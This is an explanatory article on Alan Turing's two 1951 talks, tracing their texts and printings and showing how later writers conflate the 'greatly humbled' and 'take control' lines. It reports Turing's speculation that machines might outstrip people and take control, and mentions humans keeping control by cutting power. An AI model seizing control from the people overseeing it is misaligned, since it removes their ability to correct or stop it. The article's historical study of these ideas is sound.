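# Alan Turing's 1951 remarks on machines that "take control" and humans "greatly humbled": two talks quoted as one

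## The two 1951 talks and where their texts come from

In 1951 Alan Turing told radio listeners that thinking machines would leave humans "greatly humbled" as a species, and in a lecture around the same time he said we should expect machines to "take control". Writers on artificial intelligence often combine the two remarks, or give one the title, date or setting of the other.

The "greatly humbled" line comes from "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on its Third Programme on 15 May 1951. The "take control" line comes from "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", which Turing gave to the '51 Society in Manchester in about 1951. There is a BBC transcript of the first talk. Turing's papers include typed copies of the second, and scholars disagree about whether it was broadcast.

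Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician. In 1936 he described a theoretical universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine given the right instructions. He broke German codes at Bletchley Park during the war and afterwards designed a computer, the ACE, for the National Physical Laboratory. He moved to the University of Manchester in 1948 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. Manchester had one of the few electronic computers then working anywhere. In 1950 the philosophy journal *Mind* published his *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed the Turing test. Newspapers often called the new machines "electronic brains". Most computer builders disliked the phrase, and Turing was almost alone in defending it.

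The BBC had no serious rival in British broadcasting and ran three national radio networks. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) reproduces the BBC's own estimate of their audience shares in 1949: 60% for the Light Programme, 39% for the Home Service and 1% for the Third Programme. The Home Service was a general network with news bulletins, a weekly science programme and regional versions. The Third Programme, which opened in September 1946, broadcast serious music, literature and talks, and only in the evening. It usually had experts read their own scripts instead of answering an interviewer's questions.

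### The Third Programme talk

BBC staff disagreed about whether to invite Turing to speak, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. Archibald Clow, a producer looking for new speakers, met Turing in Manchester in 1950, noticed "a definite hesitation in his speech" and advised against using him. Christopher Holme, a senior colleague, ignored the advice. He thought the ideas in Turing's *Mind* paper could reach a fairly wide audience, and wanted Turing to have room to develop them even if that took more than one talk.

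Turing's talk went into a series of five, "Automatic Calculating Machines". Its producer was Theophilus Stephen Gregory, a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic and whose own interests were philosophy and theology. The fullest account of the series is by the Open University lecturer Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, who worked from the BBC's transcripts and gives these dates:

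| Speaker | First broadcast | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hartree | 5 May 1951 | 24 June 1951 |
| Max Newman | 8 May 1951 | 26 June 1951 |
| Alan Turing | 15 May 1951 | 3 July 1951 |
| Freddie Williams | 2 June 1951 | 4 July 1951 |
| Maurice Wilkes | 5 June 1951 | 10 July 1951 |

Turing therefore spoke third, although two often-consulted sources put him second. His mother, Sara Turing, calls his lecture "the second in the series" in her 1959 biography of him (2012 edition, chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*). Her list of the other speakers leaves out Hartree, who opened the series, so Newman comes first and Turing second. The other source is the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited the standard collection of Turing's writings, *The Essential Turing* (2004). His introduction to *Can Digital Computers Think?* includes Hartree among the speakers but still puts Turing second.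 Copeland cites Sara Turing in the same passage and may have taken the number from her. The dates show that Turing was third, and Jones labels the talk "No. 3" in his 2016 list of BBC broadcasts.

The BBC's listings agree with Jones. The notice of Turing's talk gives the date of the next one as 2 June, which was Williams's date. The entry for the repeat, the BBC's *Automatic Calculating Machines*, describes it as "The recorded broadcast of May 15" and lists another talk for the following day. So the BBC played the same recording twice, and a writer who dates the talk to 3 July is giving the date of the repeat. The BBC's online index lists the repeat under the series title rather than Turing's own. The entry also misprints the name of his computer, the ACE, as "A.E.C."

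Each talk lasted about 20 minutes. The BBC put the audience for a typical Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000 in 1949, and Jones finds no sign that it grew in the next few years. Radio reception was poor in much of the country. A 1949 survey classed 35% of listeners as working class, on a rather generous definition. Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster at Harrow who later founded Oxford's Programming Research Group, listened to Turing's talk and wrote him a four-page letter as soon as it was over. Martin Armstrong reviewed the talk in the BBC's weekly magazine, *The Listener*, on 24 May. Armstrong thought it was a misuse of words to say that machines think. He also quoted the worry about where we would be if machines could think, in wording that already differs a little from Turing's script.

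According to Sara Turing, her son would not join her to hear the recording at his house, but he "plucked up courage" to listen to the repeat.

### The '51 Society lecture

The archivists at King's College, Cambridge, which holds Turing's papers, catalogued his *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* as "a lecture given to '51 Society' at Manchester" and dated it "c. 1951". Copeland's introduction to the text describes *The '51 Society* as a radio discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced at its Manchester studio, not the local club that the catalogue entry suggests. The programme was named after the year it first aired and ran for several years. Each week a guest gave a presentation and a panel then discussed it. The regulars included Newman, who was professor of mathematics at Manchester; Michael Polanyi, a philosopher who held the chair of social studies there; and Peter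 Hilton, a younger mathematician from Newman's department who had worked with Turing and Newman at Bletchley Park.

The programme certainly existed, since a catalogue entry lists a later edition, the BBC's *National Superiority and Inferiority*, in a series called *The Fifty-One Society*. The BBC recorded that 45-minute edition on 18 March 1958 and broadcast it on the Home Service in the North Region at 9.15 in the evening on 26 March. The archivists' description and Copeland's are compatible if a guest opened each programme with a prepared talk, because the typed text would then look just like a lecture to a society in Manchester.

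It is harder to establish whether and when the BBC broadcast Turing's '51 Society lecture. Copeland gives no date. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, counts both texts as 1951 BBC broadcasts but gives an exact date only for the 15 May one. Other specialists do not count the Society lecture as a broadcast. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, calls it "another 1951 lecture" in *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook where he discusses the broadcasts separately. Proudfoot writes that Turing recorded two BBC talks, both for the Third Programme, and does not mention the Society.

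Jones's work supports Hodges and Proudfoot but does not settle the question. His 2016 article ends with a list of BBC broadcasts on computers, cybernetics and the brain between 1946 and 1956. It has two entries for Turing, the Third Programme talk and a panel discussion of January 1952, and none for the '51 Society. The list includes a regional talk, from the West of England Home Service, but it covers only broadcasts that Jones knew of and whose texts survive. He could easily have missed a discussion programme from the North Region, particularly if its transcript is lost or is filed under the name of the series.

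Copeland's account is detailed, and the 1958 programme supports what he writes about the series, so listeners in the north of England probably heard the lecture. But neither the BBC listings nor Jones's work gives a date of transmission, so any exact date needs a source. The year is also uncertain. If the Society took its name from its first year on air, Turing cannot have addressed it before 1951, but the programme was still running after he died in June 1954, so he could have spoken later than 1951. The evidence supports only "about 1951", which leaves open which of the two talks came first.

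The label "Turing's BBC talk" is therefore ambiguous. It fits the Third Programme talk and probably the '51 Society lecture, and it could also mean the panel discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, which the Third Programme broadcast on 14 January 1952 and repeated on 23 January. Turing debated the question there with Newman, the neurosurgeon Sir Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, but neither of the famous lines comes from that discussion. A citation needs the title of the talk and, for the Third Programme talk, the date as well.

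### No recording, several typescripts

Neither line can be checked against a recording. The British Library (2014) knows of no recording of Turing, from the radio or elsewhere, and Hodges reports the same. The BBC recorded Turing's Third Programme talk and the other four in the series on acetate discs before transmission, but none of the discs survives. The audio that circulates was recorded by later readers. Proudfoot once had actors record one of the scripts because she had no original to play, and The Aperiodical (2018) describes a new recording of the radio talk for an exhibition on codebreaking at the Fitzwilliam Museum in Cambridge. The organisers had a BBC broadcast of Michael Ventris, who deciphered Linear B, but no recording of Turing.

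Every quotation therefore comes from a paper source, and the Third Programme talk has two independent ones. King's College holds Turing's script, *Can digital computers think?* (AMT/B/5), which is eight typed sheets with handwritten annotations. The BBC's Written Archives Centre at Caversham, near Reading, holds a transcript that BBC staff typed from the disc shortly after recording it.

The script is what Turing prepared, and the transcript is what a typist heard him say. The typists were not specialists and sometimes misheard. When Jones quoted their work, he corrected their slips without comment and adjusted the punctuation in places, so his article is not a reliable source for exact wording or punctuation. The script also shows signs of revision. Turing quotes an unnamed mathematician early in the talk, and Jones noticed that the typed words "well known" before "mathematician" are crossed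 out. Such small changes rarely alter the sense, but they can explain why two careful people quote the same sentence slightly differently.

Three typed copies of the '51 Society lecture survive at King's, in two files. AMT/B/4 contains two of them on sixteen sheets. One has pages numbered 1 to 10. The other, apparently a carbon copy, has pages numbered 96 to 101, which suggests that somebody typed it as part of a longer document. The third copy, AMT/B/20, is a typescript of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* on six sheets. The lists of Turing's papers that cataloguers made in 1977 and 1985 do not include it.

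No one has found a BBC transcript of the lecture to compare with these copies. One may still turn up, since the Written Archives Centre has several transcripts from the same series. Without one, there is no way to know whether Turing kept to his text or what the panel said in reply.

### The printed editions

The scholarly editions of both texts that people now cite appeared more than forty years after the talks. The earliest printing of the '51 Society lecture that can be established with confidence is in the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* in 1996. Sara Turing's biography of her son is worth checking before calling that printing the first, because she had access to his papers when she wrote it and the book has a chapter on his work on computers, *Computing Machinery* (2012 edition).

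The Third Programme talk came out in 1999 in volume 15 of the series *Machine Intelligence*, as part of Copeland's *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*. The bibliographic database dblp lists this edition under 1995, but Jones and Copeland both date the published volume to 1999. The two broadcasts are the Third Programme talk and the 1952 panel discussion, so the lecture must be the '51 Society text. Copeland, too, was therefore calling that text a lecture in the 1990s, and he first mentions the radio programme in *The Essential Turing*. Jones thought it curious that the 1992 volume of Turing's *Collected Works* on machine intelligence included neither broadcast.

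Between 1951 and 1999, anyone who doubted a quotation from the Third Programme talk had to visit King's College or Caversham, or trust an author who had. The standard biography, Hodges's *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), gives the broadcast only a few sentences. The '51 Society lecture was no easier to check before 1996, unless Sara Turing had printed it. A misquotation from those decades could pass from book to book without anyone being careless by the standards of the time.

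That excuse has not applied since 2004, when *The Essential Turing* printed both texts in one volume, with the "take control" passage on page 475 and the "greatly humbled" passage on pages 485 and 486. The scripts were also on the web by then, and King's College now offers scans of the typescripts to anyone who accepts its terms of use.

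## What each talk says, and how to tell them apart

The two remarks are easy to confuse partly because the talks follow much the same plan. In each, Turing argues that a machine could think, proposes teaching it instead of specifying in advance everything it will do, allows it a random element, and turns near the end to people who hate the idea. Copeland treats the two endings almost as one, calling the vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and adding that there is "more of the same" in the Third Programme talk. Turing does write there about machines outdoing people, but he reaches a different conclusion, and a short quotation can easily omit the few sentences that introduce it.

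### "Greatly humbled" in context

Most of the Third Programme talk is about whether a computer can rightly be called a brain. Turing reports that most scientists think it can't. They agree with Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an early design for a mechanical computer. She held that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could originate nothing. Turing accepts that this describes how people used computers in 1951, but denies that they could use them only in that way.

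His argument depends on what he calls universality, the property of the theoretical machine he had described in 1936. With the right programme, a digital computer can replace any other calculating machine, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate, then a computer with the right programme will behave like a brain, and Turing sees no reason not to call it one.

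Turing concedes several difficulties. The physicist Sir Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out any such calculation. The computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester machine, unless engineers found better ways of storing information. The worst difficulty was that nobody knew how to write the programme, a job Turing compares to composing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island without enough paper. He still thinks it probable that by the end of the century a machine will answer typed questions so well that an examiner will find it extremely difficult to tell the machine from a man.

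Turing also disagrees with Lovelace more strongly than the speakers before him. Jones points out that Hartree had accepted her dictum and Newman had expressed reservations. Turing objects that a programmer can give orders without knowing what will follow from them, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a programme led to something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

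Turing comes to the famous lines only after all this, when he turns from the "main rational arguments" to "the irrational arguments". He says many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea", and continues, "One can see many features which make it unpleasant." He then describes those features, explaining the dislike before he predicts anything.

Turing starts by suggesting that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than we are, "and then where should we be?" King's College Cambridge's *Turing Quotes* places that question on page 7 of the typescript. He then imagines that people stay in charge of the machines, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Here "should" is the older British form of "would", and the verb is "feel", so Turing is describing how people would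 feel if machines were more intelligent than them but still under their control.

Turing then says that a "similar danger and humiliation" threatens us from the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He says that hardly anyone would dispute this possibility in theory, but that we have lived beside these animals for so long without their growing much cleverer that we have stopped worrying, and assume it is several million years off. He considers the danger from machines "much closer" and says that, if it comes at all, it will almost certainly come "within the next millennium". He calls it "remote but not astronomically remote" and says it can reasonably "give us anxiety".

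It is unclear how much of this Turing says on his own account. In his *Listener* review, Armstrong attributed the question about where we would be to the people who dislike the idea, and the context supports this reading. But from that question onwards Turing writes "we" rather than "many people". He also gives the thousand-year estimate as his own judgement of how near the danger is, with the reservation "if it comes at all".

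Turing's refusal to offer comfort also needs careful reading, because it concerns what machines could imitate, which is a narrower subject than the danger they pose. He says that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming a human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English, responding to sex appeal or smoking a pipe. He offers no such comfort because he believes that "no such bounds can be set". He hopes that nobody will put much effort into giving machines human bodies, because he thinks the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. He ends the talk cheerfully, saying he believes that trying to make a thinking machine will help us find out how we think ourselves.

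### "Take control" in context

Turing opens the '51 Society lecture with a common claim that he means to question: "You cannot make a machine to think for you." The objection he takes most seriously comes from Gödel's theorem. Any machine we build to test mathematical statements will give no answer in some cases where a mathematician could. He replies that mathematicians with this ability also make mistakes, since a person who sometimes hits on an entirely new method will also sometimes go wrong. He sees no reason why a machine should not be fallible and inventive in the same way. Copeland treats the lecture as a broadcast on the basis of his 2001 interview with Peter Hilton, one of the panel.

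Such a machine has to learn, and Turing describes how it would be taught. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about its inner workings teaches it through a typewriter keyboard. The mechanic who built it may return it to an earlier state if it goes wrong, but may not teach it. The machine has no hands or feet and spends most of its time playing chess, Go and possibly bridge. It keeps a chronological record of its conversations and moves, and uses "indexes of experiences" to look up what it did in similar situations and what happened. The schoolmaster has two keys, representing pleasure and pain, to show it which outcomes are good.

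The random element is a tape of 0s and 1s that the machine uses to make its choices. An experimenter could steer the machine's development by fixing some of these choices. If he fixed ten of them, about one ordinary machine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would make the same ten choices by luck and develop at least as far.

In the closing paragraph, Turing asks his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that these machines are "a genuine possibility", and to look at the consequences of building them. Everything that follows depends on that assumption. He says the project would meet great opposition unless religious toleration has advanced greatly since the days of Galileo, a remark that helps to explain the word "heretical" in his title. Intellectuals would also resist, he says, because they would be "afraid of being put out of a job".

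Turing thinks that the intellectuals would probably be mistaken. They would have plenty to do in keeping their intelligence "up to the standard set by the machines", because machine thinking would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once it had started. The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concludes, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Again "should" means "would". Turing is drawing an inference from his assumption, though a modern reader may mistake it for advice.

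### What Butler wrote about machines

In the same sentence, Turing adds that the machines would take "control" in the way that Samuel Butler mentions in *Erewhon*. He had already cited the novel in his 1950 paper in *Mind*, which Copeland reprints. In the bibliography, Turing lists chapters 23 to 25, "The Book of the Machines", and dates the novel to 1865, seven years too early.

In the novel, a traveller visits a country whose people have destroyed every machine invented after a certain date, and he quotes from the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Its writer argues that machines are evolving much faster than animals ever did, and that their not being conscious now doesn't guarantee that they never will be. In the writer's view, machines don't need to revolt, because people already spend their lives feeding and tending them and depend on them more with every improvement. *The Book of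 Machines*, a page on the web forum LessWrong, reprints most of the extracts.

The machines in *Erewhon* never take control, because the inhabitants act first. Turing must be referring to the treatise's prediction that control will pass gradually to machines as people come to depend on them, since nothing in his sentence suggests an uprising.

By his own account, Butler's target was plausible argument for absurd conclusions. His argument about machines began as a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", which he signed "Cellarius" and published in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. More than thirty years later, in the revised edition of *Erewhon*, he recalled that this was the first part of the book he wrote. Soon after the novel came out, he wrote to Charles Darwin, worried that readers had misunderstood it. In that letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*,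 he calls the theory that machines are about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He says he first worked it out "for mere fun" and put it into the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible". In the *Preface to Second Edition* he also denied that he was ridiculing Darwin, as some reviewers had assumed.

Samuel Butler's 1863 article, *Darwin Among the Machines*, could mislead anyone trying to work out which talk a Turing line comes from. Butler promises considerations that may "humble our pride" and make us think seriously about the future of the human race. That sounds like the Third Programme talk, but Turing names Butler only in the '51 Society lecture. Turing may have known the article, but his 1950 bibliography lists only the novel *Erewhon*, and the likeness could be a coincidence.

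### Keeping control and losing it

In the Third Programme talk, Turing says people would feel humbled by machines more intelligent than themselves, even if they could keep the machines under control. In the '51 Society lecture, he expects the machines to take control. The two statements are consistent, since "even if we could" leaves open the possibility that we could not. Quoting "take control" before "greatly humbled" makes the humbling look like a result of losing control, which Turing never said.

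The talks also differ on timing. In the Third Programme talk, Turing's "next millennium" means the thousand years after 1951, as the contrast with several million years makes clear, not the calendar millennium that began around 2000. In the '51 Society lecture, he gives no date. He says machine thinking "would not take long" to overtake ours once it had started, but not when it would start, and he expects machines to take control only "at some stage". Neither talk supports the claim that Turing expected machines to take control within a thousand years. His forecast for the end of the century concerns only how well a machine would answer questions, so it does not support an earlier date either.

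Tone also helps to tell the talks apart. In the Third Programme talk, Turing uses the words "danger", "humiliation" and "anxiety". In the lecture, the only fear he mentions is intellectuals' fear for their jobs, and he describes the machines taking control without saying how anyone would feel about it.

### The 1996 and 2004 printings

The "greatly humbled" passage has the same wording in the versions people now use, apart from a few misspellings in an online transcription. Copeland prints it from Turing's typescript, with Turing's handwritten corrections. The '51 Society lecture first appeared in Sara Turing's 1959 biography (pages 128 to 134), where, Copeland notes, she introduced some errors. The lecture was therefore in print well before the 1996 version in *Philosophia Mathematica*, and forty years before the Third Programme talk was.

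The important difference is in the sentence about the intellectuals. In the 1996 printing, Turing says that they would find enough work "in trying, say, to keep one's intelligence up" to the machines' level. In the 2004 printing, they would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", which Turing then restates, after an "i.e.", as trying to keep up. In the longer 2004 wording, people struggle even to follow the machines, rather than only having to compete with them.

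Copeland worked from a copy in file AMT/B/4 labelled "Typist's Typescript". Somebody added the extra words to it by hand and wrote in the margin "Inserted from Turing's Typescript", and Copeland prints them in square brackets. Without them the typed sentence makes poor sense, because the "i.e." has nothing to explain. Most likely the typist skipped a phrase and somebody restored it from Turing's own copy, so the 2004 wording is the better one to quote.

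The 1996 wording is harder to trace because the journal does not identify its source. It looks like a repair of the same gap, with "say" replacing the stranded "i.e.". The journal's credit line describes the text as "reprinted", so the wording may come from Sara Turing's book, and anyone with a copy can test this by checking the sentence. A weaker hint is that the carbon copy in King's College Cambridge's *AMT/B/4* is the same length as the separate copy in *AMT/B/20*. They could be the carbon and top copy of one typing, perhaps made for her book, but only comparing the sheets could show this.

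The other differences are small. For example, Turing's pupil machine is "much more elaborate" in the 1996 printing and "more elaborate" in the 2004 one. Both printings have the same wording for "outstrip our feeble powers", the machines' conversation and "take control", so the choice of edition matters for the famous line only if a writer also quotes the sentence about keeping up. The wording of that sentence also shows which printing a quotation comes from. The quotation site Quotewise gives the 2004 wording without the brackets, so readers can't see that the bracketed words are an insertion.

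The page numbers below refer to *The Essential Turing*.

| Phrase | Talk | Page |
|---|---|---|
| "simply because they do not like the idea" | Third Programme talk | 485 |
| "where should we be?" | Third Programme talk | 485 |
| "turning off the power at strategic moments" | Third Programme talk | 485 |
| "greatly humbled" | Third Programme talk | 486 |
| "the pig or the rat" | Third Programme talk | 486 |
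| "within the next millennium" | Third Programme talk | 486 |
| "remote but not astronomically remote" | Third Programme talk | 486 |
| "a grain of comfort" | Third Programme talk | 486 |
| "You cannot make a machine to think for you" | '51 Society lecture | 472 |
| "for the sake of argument" | '51 Society lecture | 475 |
| "afraid of being put out of a job" | '51 Society lecture | 475 |
| "outstrip our feeble powers" | '51 Society lecture | 475 |
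| "converse with each other to sharpen their wits" | '51 Society lecture | 475 |
| "take control", with the reference to *Erewhon* | '51 Society lecture | 475 |

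## How the lines were combined, and how to check a quotation

Most faulty quotations from the two talks use Turing's own words, but writers join the talks together, cut words that limit a claim, or credit a line to the wrong text or year. Some do all three in one paragraph.

### Combined quotations

One of the clearest examples is *Mocking AI Panic*, a short IEEE Spectrum article by a Turing specialist (Proudfoot, 2015). Proudfoot first keeps the talks apart, attributing "where should we be?" to what she calls Turing's first BBC radio talk and "outstrip our feeble powers" to "another talk". In the next paragraph she stops distinguishing them. She reports that Turing thought ultraintelligent machines were "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and that he expected them "within the next millennium" if at all. She then writes "And then, he said," and gives the line about machines taking control.

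Turing gave the thousand-year estimate in the Third Programme talk. The line about control is from the '51 Society lecture, where he gave no date. Joined by "and then", the two lines read as a single statement from one talk, that the machines will arrive within a thousand years and afterwards take control.

Two other joins in the article are harder to spot. According to Proudfoot, Turing said that we should feel "greatly humbled" if "runaway AI comes". Turing was describing nearly the opposite case, in which people had managed to keep the machines "in a subservient position". Proudfoot also presents his remark about the pig and the rat as a dry reply to the press, which had protested when he told *The Times* that machines might compete with the human intellect. Gonçalves dates that *Times* report to 11 June 1949, almost two years before Turing mentioned pigs and rats on the radio.

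A careful reader can miss the change in the "runaway AI" version. Gonçalves prints Turing's full passage, including "Even if we could", near the start of his article. He later quotes Proudfoot's sentence and criticises her for not asking why Turing would welcome a humiliating lesson for humanity, but he doesn't mention that she has changed the condition.

Proudfoot returned to the subject in January 2018, in a post for Oxford University Press, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*. She begins with the undying machines from the lecture, moves to "greatly humbled" from the broadcast, and then says that Turing signalled his irony by citing *Erewhon* when he "added" the remark about the pig and the rat. But Turing cites *Erewhon* in the lecture, in the sentence about control, and the pig and the rat are in the broadcast, where he never mentions Butler. Combining the talks matters more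 here than in most cases because Proudfoot uses a citation from one as evidence of Turing's tone in the other.

She also changes the conclusion Turing draws from the idea that machines would not die and could talk to each other. In the Oxford University Press post, he suggests that superhuman AI would soon emerge for these reasons. In the lecture, they are reasons for expecting machines to take control once people have built them, and Turing doesn't say when that would be.

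Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) is about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's BBC Reith Lectures on AI that year. It quotes "outstrip our feeble powers" from the '51 Society lecture, then "where should we be?" from the Third Programme talk, then "take control" from the lecture again, introduced with "he concluded". This order makes machines taking control the answer to "where should we be?" In the Third Programme talk, Turing followed the question by saying we would feel humbled even if we kept control.

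Proudfoot and Prospect both close the quotation marks before moving from one talk to the other. Putting words from both talks inside a single pair would be worse, because readers couldn't see the join, but without an example there is no reason to call that form common. *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the health-information forum HIFA, joins the words of two different people in this way. Its Turing quotation contains two sentences from the '51 Society lecture and then, inside the same quotation marks, a definition of human intelligence as the ability to achieve "our objectives". That definition is Russell's, and appears word for word in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book about keeping control of AI.

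### Shortened quotations

The shortened quotation from the '51 Society lecture appears on the site Quotewise. It begins "It seems probable" and ends at "take control". An ellipsis after "our feeble powers" replaces the statement that the machines would not die. The quotation also omits Turing's reference to *Erewhon*, but a full stop in place of his comma hides that cut. Quotewise also has a longer version that includes both passages, so readers can check the short one on the same site.

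Both omissions affect the meaning. Turing's "therefore" depends partly on the machines not dying and partly on their conversing to sharpen their wits, but the short version keeps only the second reason. Without the reference to *Erewhon*, readers don't see the gradual dependence on machines that Butler describes and may well imagine a revolt.

The opening is also misleading, because the capital letter makes "It seems probable" look like the start of Turing's argument. In the lecture, the phrase comes in the middle of a sentence about intellectuals trying to keep up, some way after Turing has asked his audience to assume that thinking machines are possible. Another version in circulation is cut better. It starts with "for the sake of argument", marks where the passage about intellectuals has been omitted, and keeps both the remark that the machines would not die and the reference to *Erewhon*.

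The Third Programme talk has been misquoted in the same way. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, quotes Turing as far as "greatly humbled" and continues, "This new danger is certainly something which can give us anxiety." Turing never wrote that sentence, which joins the beginning of one of his sentences to the end of another with no ellipsis. The cut removes the pig and the rat, "if it comes at all", the thousand years and "remote", so Turing sounds much more urgent than he was. Wilks, an AI researcher, had no obvious reason to exaggerate Turing's urgency, since he was arguing that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence were closer to science fiction than to AI research.

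Russell makes the same cuts in *Human Compatible* but marks them with ellipses. Wilks gave his lecture in May 2019, some months before the book came out, so he probably didn't take the passage from there. Both men most likely used an earlier shortened version, perhaps from one of Russell's talks, and the ellipses were dropped before it reached Wilks. The matching cuts are the only evidence for this.

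Quoting a single word can mislead if it leaves out a qualification. The 2018 Oxford University Press post reports that Turing called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", but omits "but not astronomically remote", which Proudfoot had included in 2015. Soon afterwards, the post argues that the time to plan for such machines is far off.

Some writers change the wording of the line. A column for the digital-rights network APC has Turing predict that "we should expect the machines to take control", without "have to", which makes the line even easier to mistake for advice. *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*, a ScienceNorway page containing a speech by Russell, also drops "have to" in its introduction, which quotes Turing as saying "We should expect that machines will take control". Russell's own text, a few paragraphs down, has the correct wording.

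### Wrong and vague source labels

Prospect also gives the wrong source for its Turing quotations. It describes his 1950 paper in *Mind* and then introduces the lines from the two talks as things he said "at the time", but none of them is in the paper. A reader who checks could still wrongly conclude that the paper is the source, because Prospect goes on to say that Turing cited *Erewhon*, and the 1950 paper does cite it.

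The HIFA post is further from the correct date. It places Turing's remark about machines taking control in 1936, "in his early twenties". That was the year he described his universal machine. The post summarizes Russell's Reith Lectures, so its writer may have combined two things that Russell said about Turing.

More often the label is correct but too vague to identify the talk. Wilks writes only "Turing's (1951) warning". The technology magazine Information Age places the "take control" line in "a talk in 1951" and follows it with another Turing quotation, which it correctly credits to "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Because the magazine gives no other title, a hurried reader could easily attach this one to both quotations.

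A writer can also get the year right but misstate what Turing was discussing. In the ScienceNorway speech, given at a banquet for the Kavli Prizes in Oslo, Russell asks how we can "retain power, forever" over entities more powerful than ourselves. He says that Turing "considered this question in 1951" and gives the "take control" line as his conclusion. But in the '51 Society lecture, Turing never discussed how people might keep power over the machines. Russell then adds his own judgement, "Hurt, in other words, and lots of it," which nothing in Turing's sentence supports.

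### Russell and the spread of the two lines

Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has quoted both lines to large audiences. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, filmed in April 2017, he read out the "greatly humbled" sentence and credited it to "Alan Turing in 1951", without giving a title or occasion (Russell, 2017). The TED talk had more than 1.4 million views by the time one website copied the transcript.

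*Human Compatible* is much more careful. Russell quotes the two passages separately, and places "take control" in a lecture in Manchester and "greatly humbled" in a broadcast on the Third Programme. He keeps Turing's remark that the machines would not die and his reference to *Erewhon*, but he too begins at "It seems probable", which leaves out the assumption Turing made before that. Russell doesn't give either talk's title beside the quotations, and only the lecture has an endnote number.

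Even so, some of Russell's commentary goes beyond the quotations. He says that Turing "repeated these concerns" on the radio, which implies that the lecture came first, but the evidence doesn't show which did. He also calls turning off the power Turing's "response" to the danger and later a "solution" that Turing suggested, but Turing mentioned it only as an example of how people might keep control.

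At the end of the same chapter, Russell quotes Turing's phrase "give us anxiety" exactly, but applies it to a machine whose intelligence grows enormously in days or weeks. Turing was describing a danger that might arrive within the next thousand years.

The summary of a later talk by Russell, in *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, doesn't quote Turing. It says that Turing predicted machines would take control and was "wrong to think that doom is inevitable". In the lecture, Turing doesn't mention doom and leaves open whether machines taking control would be bad for people.

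No one has documented how the errors passed from one writer to another, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The talks are easy to confuse because they have similar structures and dates, and *The Essential Turing* prints the two passages about ten pages apart. The citation "Turing (1951)" could refer to either talk. Gonçalves avoids this problem by adding letters to the edition's year, citing the Third Programme talk as 2004c and the '51 Society lecture as 2004d.

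The mistaken dates of 1950 and 1936 probably arose when two writers misdated a short version of the Turing quotation that Russell had read out in his first Reith Lecture. The Prospect writer attended that lecture, and the HIFA post summarises the series. Both start the quotation at "Once the machine thinking method had started", which leaves out "it seems probable that" and makes Turing sound more certain. Both also omit his statement that the machines would not die. The transcript of the lecture would settle whether Russell read out this version.

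Proudfoot's combined quotation needs another explanation, because she knew the texts well. Her companion article in IEEE Spectrum gives the title of the Third Programme talk and describes the series it belonged to. She probably joined the lines while fitting many quotations into a short magazine piece.

### Repairing the 2015 quotation

Readers can check a passage like Proudfoot's by looking up each quoted piece separately, since a web search for the whole passage will mostly find other copies of the same mistake. In *The Essential Turing*, "remote but not astronomically remote" and "within the next millennium" are on page 486, in "Can Digital Computers Think?", and the line about taking control is on page 475, in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". The linking words "And then, he said" are Proudfoot's and have to be removed, because no rewording of them could make the two passages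 one statement.

Checking a quotation also means checking what its pronouns refer to. In Proudfoot's paragraph, the "it" in "If it comes at all" seems to mean the arrival of ultraintelligent machines. In the talk it means "this new danger", the possibility that machines might supersede us. Turing was therefore calling the danger remote, not the arrival of thinking machines. In the same talk, he forecast that machines would give convincing typed answers by the end of the century.

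The last step is to restore what the quotation leaves out. Proudfoot keeps the reservation "if it comes at all", so the Third Programme half needs only its title and date. The '51 Society half needs more, because she leaves out Turing's assumption, his reasons and *Erewhon*. A repaired version could read:

In "Can Digital Computers Think?", broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Turing called the danger that machines might supersede us "remote but not astronomically remote". He thought that, if it came at all, it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium". In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a lecture given to the '51 Society in Manchester around 1951, he assumed "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would probably soon overtake us, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.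 He concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage, in the way Samuel Butler mentions in *Erewhon*. The first passage is on page 486 of Jack Copeland's edition, *The Essential Turing* (2004), and the second is on page 475.

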